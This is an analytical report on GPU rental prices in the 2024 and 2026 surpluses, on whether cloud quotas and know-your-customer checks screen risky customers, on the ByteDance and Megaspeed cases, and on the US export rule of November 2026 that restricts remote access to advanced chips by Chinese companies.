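By the start of 2024, several providers were charging about $2.85 an hour for an H100. That August, H100s were auctioned for $1 to $2 an hour, but only for small amounts of time, so those prices overstate how cheap H100s had become for most customers. Longer rentals got cheaper too, with one-year contracts falling to $1.70 an hour by October 2025.

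China also had a surplus in 2024. KrASIA's *Nvidia GPU rentals drop sharply, but experts say no cause for panic* reports that H100 rents fell by about half in ten months, after operators built huge computing centers before they had customers to fill them. The article gives the new price as about $10,500 a month per card, which would be more than $14 an hour. The figure is probably for an eight-card machine, or about $1.80 per GPU-hour.

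### What sellers relaxed and what they kept

Some sellers changed their terms much more than others. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) divides the market into hyperscalers, four giant neoclouds, a couple of dozen smaller ones, and brokers and marketplaces that own no GPUs. It also describes clusters that venture capital firms set up for the companies they invest in. The table combines this account with Cheah's and TrendForce's *Why GPU Rental Prices Keep Falling*, which summarizes a Financial Times report from autumn 2025.

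| Seller | What became easier | What stayed in place |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | Some H100 prices fell in 2024 | Zero default quotas, checks on account history, and mostly steady prices in 2025 |
| Neoclouds | Long contracts from about $2.85 an hour, down from more than $4 | A preference for commitments of three to five years |
| Holders of unused reserved clusters | Auctions at $1 to $2 an hour, for days or weeks | Clusters of usually 64 to 512 GPUs |
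| Venture capital firms | 512 or about 1,000 GPUs for short periods, below the market price | Only for companies they back, in exchange for shares |

Minimum rental terms fell furthest in China. AI companies there had typically rented several machines for a year at a time. By late 2024, according to a source in KrASIA's article, some computing centers were renting out a few GPU cards for a few hours.

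The hyperscalers had less reason to compete for new customers. TrendForce reports that they were still charging more than $4 an hour for an A100 when some small rivals charged $0.40. Most startups and research institutions that rented GPUs were already tied to a hyperscaler, so the small providers had to compete for the few that weren't. Microsoft may not have had a surplus. Patel and Nishball estimate that in 2024 it was spending about $200 million a month on GPUs from neoclouds, and a company that has to rent GPUs from its competitors has no reason to look for new customers for them.

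There is much less evidence that sellers asked fewer questions than there is about prices and terms. Neither Cheah nor KrASIA describes what marketplaces or computing centers asked new customers. A seller that rented out a few cards for an afternoon was unlikely to interview every customer, but it may still have checked identities or limited how much a new account could spend. Patel and Nishball compare some marketplaces to Amazon's and say that brokers usually involve more human contact. On such a marketplace, the customer might never speak to the owner of the machines.

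The hyperscalers rationed GPUs as before during the surplus, but customers who failed their checks could go elsewhere. In 2025, the year one-year H100 contracts reached their lowest price, Google still refused a student a single small GPU. An overseer who looked only at AWS, Google and Microsoft would have seen their quotas in place and missed the startups renting out spare clusters.

### How many linked GPUs a stranger could rent in 2024

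By the formula, one of the cheapest clusters, with 512 H100s, would do about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. That is 1.6 percent of the computation in the worked example, and it would cost about $2.2 million at $2 per GPU-hour. A customer would have needed more than 60 such clusters to reach 32,500 H100s, and the clusters would not have shared a fast network.

Neoclouds had larger clusters, though most of the new ones had 2,048 GPUs or fewer, according to Patel and Nishball. In nine months, 2,048 H100s could have done 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, for about $27 million at $2 per GPU-hour. That is only a fifth of the compute in the worked example, but it is close to the estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, which was still among the best models in early 2024.

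It is less clear whether an unknown customer could get a large cluster. Cheah counted more than 50 H100 clusters of over 16 machines worldwide, more than the number of teams looking for one to train models from scratch. Their owners therefore had reason to consider new buyers. But neoclouds were still pushing for long commitments, and a three-year contract for 2,048 H100s at $2.85 per GPU-hour would cost about $153 million.

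The best evidence that even larger clusters were available is Cheah's remark that the biggest developers had outgrown clusters of about 1,000 machines, and that these were coming onto the public market. If each machine had eight GPUs, such a cluster would have 8,000 H100s, enough to exceed GPT-4's training compute in 90 days. But Cheah also says that building one cost more than $50 million, which would buy only about 1,000 H100s at $50,000 each, so the clusters may have had far fewer than 8,000 GPUs.

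Cheah also expected the price of large clusters to stay at $2.90 an hour or more, because customers who needed them had no alternative. One provider, Voltage Park, already charged more for H100s connected by InfiniBand, a fast network suited to training, than for those on ordinary Ethernet. There could therefore be a surplus of GPUs without a surplus of clusters able to train a large model.

In 2024, an unknown customer with money could probably have rented a few hundred linked H100s and might have negotiated for 2,000. Nobody in these accounts describes such a customer renting more than 2,000, and the customer almost certainly could not have rented 32,500 in one place.

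### The surplus of November 2026

The first surplus ended in late 2025, when demand for H100s held up even as newer chips arrived. In the shortage that followed, AI labs and hyperscalers took nearly all new capacity on five-year contracts. The market changed within a few weeks in November 2026.

财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, reports that rental prices fell 30 to 40 percent for multi-year contracts on some of Nvidia's most advanced chips. It adds that Cheah had just obtained three- to five-year contracts for B200s and B300s at 20 percent below October's average.

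SemiAnalysis found a smaller drop of 10 percent in contract prices for the B300 and GB300 in November, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). This was the first monthly fall on record for most of these contracts. The larger figures describe particular chips and deals, so 10 percent is probably the better guide to the whole market.

The clearest case is SpaceX, which cut rental prices for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by up to about 35 percent, according to a SemiAnalysis client report cited in 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the price fell from $15–$15.50 an hour to $10–$12, about what large customers such as Anthropic and Google already paid. Small customers had apparently been paying at least a quarter more for the same chips because the chips were scarce.

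Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SpaceX is offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 per GPU-hour, below the market price of $6.53. If it found no tenants at that price, it would lose about $6 million a day in rent.

As in 2024, some of the extra supply comes from AI startups that The Information described as having spare servers. They have the same reason to accept a low price as the startups that resold H100s then.

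### Why some prices still rose

These falls are from a very high peak. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Liquid Compute, a startup building an exchange for computing capacity, put the B300 at $7.19 an hour on November 24, down 7 percent since the end of October but 58 percent above the price a year earlier. *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that H100 and H200 prices also rose in the week that ended on November 28.

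| Measure | Chip | Change | Latest price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis contract prices | B300 and GB300 | Down 10 percent in November | Not given |
| Ornn rental index | B300 | Down 24 percent since mid-October | Not given |
| Liquid Compute index | B300 | Down 7 percent in under a month | $7.19 |
| EconoTimes implied price | B300 | Down 5.7 percent in a week | $10.85 |
| Ornn rental index | B200 | Down 8.8 percent, November 8 to 24 | Not given |
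| EconoTimes implied price | B200 | Up 4.7 percent in a week | $9.52 |

All four measures of B300 rental prices fell, but the evidence on older chips is mixed. Price levels also differ between indexes because they cover different kinds of rental. A one-week rise or fall in a single index is therefore weak evidence for or against a surplus.

Cluster size explains some of the difference. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said rents were falling for deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer, while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk has an interest in saying so, since SpaceX rents out both kinds. But Cheah expected the same split in 2024, when large clusters with fast networks kept their premium.

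New chips also remain hard to buy. Stan cites a Taiwanese newspaper's report that new B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, so a customer who needs GPUs soon will do better renting GPUs that someone else no longer wants.

### How far export rules caused the surplus

A US rule that took effect on November 19 restricts data centers abroad from using advanced American chips to serve Chinese companies. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, writes that these companies dominated the rental market in Southeast Asia, so the rule left data centers there looking for other customers. Liquid Compute's chief executive told Bloomberg that Asia-Pacific neoclouds with Chinese customers had spare capacity and were trying to sell it in the United States.

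The timing suggests that the rule was not the main cause. Ornn's B300 price peaked in mid-October and Liquid Compute's at the end of that month, but the US government did not release the rule's text until November 16. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the industry had generally expected parts of the rule, so sellers may have acted early, but the fall probably had other causes as well.

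The rule also looks like a secondary cause in SemiAnalysis's figures. SemiAnalysis attributes about 300 megawatts of newly available computing to the rule. Nvidia's partners are bringing more than 600 megawatts online, mostly for contracts of one to three years, and SpaceX is building 3,000 megawatts that it plans to offer for short rentals. The rule accounts for about 8 percent of the three combined. Its share of what customers can rent today is larger, because the Asian data centers already have their machines while SpaceX is still building.

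Anthropic's decision about the H200s had no apparent connection with the rule. According to Parekh's account of the SemiAnalysis report, SpaceX had its own reasons to lower prices, because most of its leases are short and many newer Nvidia chips will arrive in 2027. JPMorgan expects shipments of AI chips to grow from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, so supply could keep growing after new tenants take the Asian capacity.

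It's harder to say whether demand has weakened. According to The Information, as relayed by 财联社, higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centers have cooled AI companies' demand for chips. SemiAnalysis disagrees and attributes the lower prices to new supply. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that businesses are using AI much more, but their spending on it has slowed sharply because AI companies have cut their prices. If that continues, AI labs may have less money to rent GPUs, even though their customers want more computing.

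### What the new surplus offers an unknown customer

The clusters now available are much more powerful than those of 2024. SemiAnalysis found that buyers can reserve 20,000 GB300s starting in February 2027. By the formula, they would finish the worked example in about 58 days. At Liquid Compute's B300 price, the GPU time would cost about $200 million, but a customer required to sign for a full year would owe about $1.3 billion.

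SpaceX's 50,000 H200s could also finish the run in about 58 days, if one customer took them all and they shared a fast network. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the run would still need about 70 million GPU-hours, or $350 million at $5 per GPU-hour. If SpaceX offered the customer the same 90-day notice period that Anthropic and Google have, the customer could avoid paying for years of computing it didn't need.

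A limit that treated 5,000 GPUs as too few to matter would now be a mistake, even though Musk would call a cluster of that size small. At 40 percent utilization, 5,000 Blackwell GPUs would take about 230 days to reach 10^26 FLOP with 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, they could do it in about 116 days, for $140 million to $170 million at SpaceX's new prices. The run would probably take longer in practice, because Musk's cheaper deployments are the ones that don't need fast connections between GPUs.

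None of these offers shows that the seller would accept an unknown customer. 华尔街见闻 expects the extra supply to help young AI labs that larger customers had shut out, but such labs usually have known founders and investors. A customer with neither would still have to pay in advance or convince the seller and its lenders that it could pay.

SpaceX may also be less desperate for tenants than its price cuts suggest. Musk says the company wants to rent GB300s from others to run its AI model, Grok, so that it can use the unrented GPUs at its Colossus 2 data center entirely for training. A seller that can use its spare machines loses less by refusing a customer it has doubts about. A startup with a prepaid cluster and no model left to train doesn't have that option, so a stranger would probably find it easier to persuade.

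## Testing whether rationing separates risky customers from safe ones

GPU rationing separates rich customers from poor ones much better than it separates risky customers from safe ones. It stops an anonymous account from renting thousands of GPUs, and it gives providers a reason to look closely at anyone who asks for that many. But Google refused a student a single small GPU, while companies whose access to advanced chips worried the US government have rented thousands of them abroad.

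### The case that rationing works as a screen

Default quotas keep an anonymous account far below frontier scale, even at Nebius, whose default is unusually generous. Anyone who wants a frontier-scale cluster therefore has to go through the provider's staff, who can ask questions and refuse the request.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed to the US government that cloud companies run "know your customer" (KYC) checks, which banks use to establish who their clients are, on anyone who rents enough computation to train a frontier model. A customer's total builds up hour by hour, so a provider can't be sure in advance who will cross the threshold. Egan and Heim answer that GPUs are scarce, so customers have to request thousands of them ahead of time. Developers also want their GPUs in one connected cluster,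 and a purchase worth tens of millions of dollars usually involves a sales team that wants to be sure of payment. They argue that, in practice, cloud companies already know about the large orders.

Egan and Heim also expect most customers to use either far less computation than the threshold or far more. If so, a provider can ignore almost everyone and examine the rest carefully. For customers who approach the threshold gradually, they suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A provider would cut off anyone who reached the threshold without passing the checks.

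The gap between small and large customers has probably narrowed since 2023. Egan and Heim suggested a threshold at about the level of GPT-4's training run, which only a handful of models had reached at the time. Epoch AI's 2025 count of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP suggests that a threshold near that level would now cover many more developers. But according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies train models at the very largest scale, and they do so only once or twice a year.

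Rationing also delays new customers, who may have to build up months of billing history, wait for a data center to open and negotiate a contract. The delay gives a provider or a government a chance to notice a customer, but only if someone is looking.

Renting also helps oversight because, as Egan and Heim point out, a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while an exporter can't take back a chip it has sold. A provider that discovers a dangerous training run after a month can still stop it.

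### What a provider's records can reveal

Cloud companies keep records of large customers whether or not a regulator asks for them. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that providers help regulators by protecting AI models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers are doing, and refusing service to those who break the rules. They studied providers' privacy policies and interviewed six companies to find out what data providers hold and how easily a customer could falsify it.

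| Type of data | Do providers have it? | Can a customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
| Type and number of machines, hours used | Yes, for billing | Very difficult or impossible |
| Power use and network traffic of the cluster | Yes | To some extent, probably by running more slowly |
| How busy each GPU is | Some do | To some extent, probably by running more slowly |
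| Code and training data | No | Providers normally can't inspect it |

Records are most reliable about the size of a job and least reliable about the customer's identity, so a provider can be fairly sure that someone is renting enough GPUs to train a large model, but less sure who it is. For an order of 32,500 H100s, credit checks would supply some of the missing information about the customer.

Providers can also estimate whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. Training usually keeps thousands of GPUs busy at a steady rate, with regular traffic between them and little external traffic. In one set of experiments that Heim and colleagues cite, software identified with 95 percent accuracy which of ten kinds of AI model a machine was working on.

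The researchers warn that these results may not carry over to a commercial data center, because they mostly ran standardized jobs themselves, on few types of hardware. Even a 5 percent error rate could be too high if every alarm went to a regulator. But providers have few large customers, so checking only those would produce few false alarms. If a provider checked 10,000 customers and wrongly flagged 5 percent, it would have 500 innocent ones to investigate. With 50 frontier-scale customers, it would have two or three, and its staff could call them.

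A provider may know that a customer is training a large model without knowing what the model is for. According to Heim and colleagues, a provider can't currently verify the training data or the safety tests without seeing the customer's code or data. They hope this will change with "confidential computing", which uses security features in the chip to let customers prove a particular fact about their work while keeping the rest secret. Developers haven't yet shown that this works reliably for large training runs.

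*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that each provider use the same records, and the formula from the worked example in reverse, to calculate how much computation each customer had used. Twice a year, the provider would send the totals to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, or to auditors. The reports would be useful, but a customer could start and finish a 90-day training run between two of them.

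*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes checking customers before a training run begins. Providers would have to deny frontier-scale computing to anyone they had not verified, and regulators would inspect their records. A cautious sales team might already do something similar, but under this proposal the provider couldn't make an exception for a valued customer.

### The case against relying on it

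Sellers ration computing capacity according to whether a customer will pay, which has little to do with whether the customer is dangerous. The two criteria sometimes conflict. Egan and Heim list warning signs that a KYC check might look for, including money from an unclear source and a request for much more computation than today's leading models need. A seller might welcome such a large order, especially if the customer offered to pay for all of it in advance.

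Providers can't rely on a customer's stated purpose to tell whether the customer is risky because, as Egan and Heim acknowledge, they have trouble checking it. Cloud companies promise their customers privacy, and some sell services designed so that the provider can't see a customer's data. The size of an order doesn't reveal its purpose either, since training a model and serving it to millions of users both take many GPUs. Egan and Heim suggest starting with how the customer wants the GPUs connected and how long it uses them, which the provider already knows.

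Providers also don't combine what they know, so if one refuses a customer, the others may never hear about it. US competition law may limit how much rival cloud companies can tell each other about their customers, although Egan and Heim note that American regulators have accepted similar sharing about cybersecurity threats. The two recommended official guidance on this in 2023. Three years later, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* still called for a platform where providers could share information, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described incomplete coverage as the main limitation of billing records. A customer who used several accounts or intermediaries might therefore look smaller to each provider than it was.

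Finally, a provider can waive its own rules, and no regulator fines a cloud company for raising a customer's quota too generously. Banking history suggests that such voluntary checks are fragile, because even legal duties did little until someone enforced them. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators failed to enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

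Turning rationing into a mandatory check would raise other objections. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites criticism that know-your-customer (KYC) checks by cloud companies conflict with privacy rules, and doubts that providers could legally and profitably monitor use on the scale required. The privacy objection is stronger for small customers than for large ones. Heim and colleagues reply that frontier developers are companies, while laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals.

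*Beyond Training* (2026) reviews another objection, that capable open-weight models have made controls on computing partly obsolete because people can run them without one of a few big clouds. The objection applies to misuse of existing models, but a group that wants to train a new frontier model still needs a large cluster.

### Chinese companies that rented GPUs abroad

The best evidence on how providers treat risky customers who can pay comes from Chinese technology companies. Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, partly because of their possible military uses. But Egan and Heim noted in 2023 that the restrictions did not stop Chinese companies from using the same chips through the cloud, and this was often lawful until the rule of November 2026. When it was lawful, the main obstacle was often the provider's own judgment.

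ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, rented more than 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Norway from Nscale, a British GPU cloud company. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reports that the formal customer was a Singaporean subsidiary called Spring. Nscale's filings for a US stock-market listing did not directly mention ByteDance, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer.

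Spring, a customer that the US government might consider risky, provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale could hardly have refused such an important customer for long. According to Morales, the deal with Spring also helped Nscale win contracts worth billions of dollars with Anthropic and Microsoft.

Nscale apparently signed more such deals. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that Tencent, another large Chinese company, would use 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia. The report relies on unnamed sources, and it describes future access, which doesn't show that Tencent has used the chips.

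ByteDance had a still larger plan, a $2.5 billion project to deploy 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026). The provider, Aolani Cloud, was much less well known than Nscale's other customers or the hyperscalers. Aolani said in March that it was operating only about $100 million of hardware, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026). That is 4 percent of the project's reported value, so most of the chips were not yet running there.

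The table shows how long each group of GPUs would take to finish the worked example, assuming 16-bit numbers, 40 percent utilization and a fast network connecting all the GPUs.

| Customer and place | GPUs | Status when reported | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Norway | More than 2,000 B200s | Rented | Up to about 580 days |
| Tencent, Indonesia | 6,000 GB300s | Planned | About 190 days |
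| ByteDance, Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | Mostly not yet running | About 32 days |

The Norwegian cluster alone could exceed the European Union's 10^25 FLOP threshold in about two months. These reports don't show that ByteDance used it for one large training run, or that any of the companies planned to build something dangerous. The companies count as risky here only because the US government saw a security risk in their access to advanced chips, and the government's view varied. The Online Citizen notes that President Trump approved limited H200 exports to China in January 2026, ten months before the government tightened the rules on renting.

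Chinese companies seem to have worried more about new US restrictions than about cloud companies refusing them. *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report from November, cites three people familiar with the matter who said companies were trying to rent GPUs abroad because they feared such restrictions. Customers who expected cloud companies to refuse them would have had less reason to hurry.

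The US government also had incomplete information about these rentals. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS was mapping them in August 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, a powerful Chinese model, drew attention to the gap in the rules. Providers must have known who was paying them, but their records were separate and did not produce a warning.

### The Megaspeed inquiry

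Megaspeed, a neocloud in Singapore, is a different kind of test because it was little known but obtained an enormous number of chips. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says Megaspeed won Nvidia's approval within four days of its creation in 2023 and became its largest customer in Southeast Asia. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) dates the company to 2015, when it had another name, so the four days apparently count from when it became a cloud company. By comparison, Google told a customer with a five-day-old account to wait a billing cycle before getting more GPUs.

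Megaspeed has acquired more than 136,000 GPUs, worth $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion, since 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). That is more than four times the number in the worked example, although Megaspeed's GPUs were not all in one cluster.

Much of the money came from the Chinese company Alibaba, which is much better known. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, describes internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. They include a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems from Apex, Alibaba's Singaporean subsidiary, and a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems. At about $3.5 million each, the 440 systems were probably racks of 72 GPUs. If so, the order included nearly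 32,000 GPUs, which could finish the worked example in about 37 days.

Apex paid Megaspeed so much in advance that Megaspeed had no need to ask whether its customer could afford the machines. Instead, Apex wanted protection in case Megaspeed didn't meet its obligations. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, found that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had pledged equipment to Apex in June 2024 as security against such a failure.

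The internal records don't show who eventually used the computing power or whether Chinese companies reached it over the internet. They also contain no evidence of chips arriving in China. Nvidia said in Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* (2025) that it had repeatedly visited Megaspeed's sites, found a cloud service that the export rules permitted, and confirmed that the GPUs were where they should be. Site visits can't establish who is using the GPUs from abroad, even when they confirm that the machines are still in the building.

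Nvidia's refusal to sell to Megaspeed was not enough alone to end Megaspeed's supply of Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026) reports that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after that.

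Megaspeed's landlord, Bain Capital's data center unit, also removed it as a tenant. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that the landlord was trying to raise billions of dollars for new data centers in Thailand and Malaysia, so a tenant under investigation could have put off its lenders. This is some evidence that concern for its reputation can lead a company to refuse a risky customer without a legal order, although the landlord acted only after the suspicions were public.

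A more careful check might have raised questions sooner. In *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, Ganguly (2026) used corporate records to trace a network of companies connecting Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment. Egan and Heim wanted providers to collect this kind of ownership information before a large sale, though such links don't prove wrongdoing.

Megaspeed denies breaking any rules. It says it cooperated with US inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to count its GPUs and review its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The United States blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex on November 23, 2026, over concerns that they might divert chips to unauthorized users. Alibaba disputes the decision about Apex. The case doesn't establish that anyone misused the computing power, but it shows how much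 a new company could obtain with a rich customer's backing.

### Sorting the known cases

A screen can fail by admitting a risky customer or by refusing a safe one. The table sorts some known cases. Customers count as risky if a government treated their access as a security concern, and as safe if nothing suggests they were dangerous.

| | Admitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Risky** | ByteDance, which rented more than 2,000 B200s; Megaspeed, until June 2025 | Megaspeed, which Nvidia stopped supplying in June 2025 but which kept importing its chips |
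| **Safe** | Startups that rented clusters in 2023 to train their own models | The student who wanted one T4; the postdoctoral researcher who wanted a second L4; Shank's new company |

Counting the known cases of each kind would not give an error rate. Safe customers who are refused complain on forums, and journalists investigate risky customers who got GPUs. But a provider that turned away a dangerous customer would have little reason to announce it, and neither would the customer. Providers could therefore have refused many more risky customers than the known cases suggest.

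Providers in these cases refused customers who wanted a few GPUs and had little to spend, which cost the providers almost no revenue and prevented almost no risk. The risky customers they accepted wanted thousands of GPUs and brought enough money to transform their business.

But none of these cases shows an unknown group getting thousands of GPUs without a major company behind it. ByteDance and Tencent are famous, and Megaspeed had Alibaba's money. The evidence contradicts the claim that rationing stops risky customers in general, but rationing may still stop those who have no reputation and no backer.

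### Whether unknown groups lack only GPUs

No obscure group is known to have trained a frontier model, but this doesn't show that rationing stopped such groups. They may also lack the money, skilled staff and data to train one, even if every cloud company were willing to sell them GPU time.

The cost alone is a serious obstacle. The worked example would take about $190 million in GPU time at October's price. Developers also run many experiments before and after the main training run, and Egan and Heim estimate that total computation can be two to four times that of the training run. This would bring the bill to between $380 million and $770 million, excluding salaries and data.

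Some of the evidence favors this explanation. In two cases, something other than a cloud company's refusal decided who trained large models. Many of the startups that gave up their clusters in 2024 had GPUs but no longer wanted to train their own models, though their clusters were far below frontier scale and so are an imperfect comparison. Chinese companies with money and expert staff found GPUs to rent, even though they were exactly the customers Washington was worried about.

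The distinction matters because lack of money and skill is becoming less of an obstacle. Magic's results suggest that a skilled team can manage with much less computation, and anyone can study open-weight models. If lack of money and skill is mainly what has stopped risky customers, rationing has never really been tested, and its apparent success so far is little evidence of how well it will work when more groups can afford to try.

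Providers' refusal records would be the most direct evidence. An overseer could ask how many customers requested more than 1,000 GPUs, how many of those could show they had the money and a capable team, and why the provider refused any who did. It would also need to know whether the refused customers got GPUs elsewhere. If providers had turned away many such customers and few had found another seller, rationing would partly explain who can train large models. If hardly any had applied, the other obstacles would be the better explanation.

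The surplus that began in late 2026 offers another test. If access to GPUs has been the main obstacle, new developers should appear as sellers accept shorter contracts and smaller customers. But lower rents also help groups that are short of money, so the most informative cases would be newcomers who could have paid the old price but couldn't find a seller.

An overseer could also test providers directly by setting up a new company with real funds and no history, and having it request quotes for clusters of 500, 5,000 and 30,000 GPUs. The company would stop before signing anything. The overseer could vary the size of the advance payment and the description of the project to see whether either changes the provider's answer.

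## Comparing commercial quotas with limits set by law and by the chipmaker

Since November 19, 2026, a US export rule has limited how much computing power foreign data centers can give Chinese companies without a license. Nvidia has added its own conditions for the cloud companies that buy its chips. Unlike commercial quotas, these limits are meant to keep advanced computing away from particular customers. But they apply by nationality, so an unknown customer from Canada or Switzerland could still rent enough H100s for frontier-scale training if a provider was willing.

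### What the US rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds section 744.24 to the US export regulations. A company now needs a license to supply advanced chips if it knows they are for a data center that will give "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. A customer counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

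Computing power becomes significant when the chips involved add up to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of a chip's power. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on license applications case by case.

A seller is still bound by the rule if it avoids asking about its customers, because US export regulations treat awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it. The new rule also requires chip exporters and data centers to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. According to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, data centers serving companies from these countries must also identify their end users.

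The rule also applies if a data center's customers change later. If a neocloud in Norway bought H100s for European customers and later rented 2,000 of them to a Chinese company, it would then need a license. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to an owner that had no part in the original export.

Earlier rentals by Chinese companies were often lawful because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In May, guidance from BIS (2026) confirmed that selling advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent required a license, wherever the company was. The new rule restricts some of these rentals by controlling the supply of chips to the data center. It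 doesn't redefine renting as exporting, so it apparently doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents GPUs inside the United States.

A second part of the rule requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. The license requirement could reduce the number of GPUs for rent in those countries, but it doesn't limit how many one customer can have.

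### How much computing power 12 million TPP is

A chip's TPP is its peak speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with:

> TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers it runs twice as fast, but the numbers are half as long, so the TPP is the same. Dividing 12 million by 15,800 gives about 760 H100s, or 95 machines with eight GPUs each.

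At 40 percent utilization, 760 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, roughly one-fortieth of the 10^26 FLOP in the worked example. The 90-day run would cost about $4.5 million at October's price. The same GPUs would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

The table converts some of the commercial limits into TPP, assuming that the customer rents H100s or H200s, which have about the same rating.

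| | GPUs | Aggregate TPP | Compared with the legal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius' default quotas in one European region | 64 | 1 million | 8 percent |
| Largest single Google calendar request | 640 | 10 million | 84 percent |
| Threshold in the US rule | 760 | 12 million | Equal |
| AWS's limit on Capacity Blocks for one organization | 2,048 | 32 million | 2.7 times |
| Worked example | 32,500 | 514 million | 43 times |

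For a new customer, default quotas are much stricter than the law. For a Chinese company with a good payment history, the law could be stricter, because a provider might be willing to rent it thousands of GPUs but the law would require a license first.

Counting TPP has an advantage over counting GPUs or vCPUs because the limit doesn't weaken as chips improve. The threshold allows only about 300 Grace Blackwell GPUs because each has a TPP of about 40,000.

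But TPP doesn't measure how long a customer uses its GPUs. A customer just under the threshold could keep them for 270 days and do about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. If it trained with 8-bit numbers, it could do up to twice as much, enough to pass the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The same 760 H100s could match the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 in a little over four months, and the compute used for Magic's $500,000 run in about six days. So the US threshold is far below frontier scale, but a skilled team could still train a useful model under it.

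The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, an earlier US rule, would have been more generous in one respect. It had an exception for small orders, which Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* puts at 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year, or about 1,700 H100s. The old and new figures aren't directly comparable, because the old one limited how many chips a buyer received and the new one concerns how much computing power a data center provides. The government never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and the November rule formally repealed it.

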